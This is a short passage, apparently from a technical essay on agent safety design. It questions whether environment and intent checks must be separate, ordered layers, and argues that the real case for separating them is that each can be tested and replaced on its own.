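The argument also depends on requirements that don't apply to every agent. One is that the check on the environment must finish before the action starts. This makes sense for a robot, but a database can verify that a booking is still cancelled and record the refund in one indivisible step, so the two checks needn't be separate. Another is that the check on intent must come before any action, because actions in the physical world can't be undone. But L3M can restore an edited file, and an airline can cancel a refund it hasn't paid yet.

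The better argument for separate layers is that people can test and replace them one at a time. If the airline keeps its check on the passenger's wishes apart from its check on the booking, it can measure how often each fails and change the model behind the first without re-examining the second. However, the layers need code to connect them, and that code becomes part of the trusted computing base.
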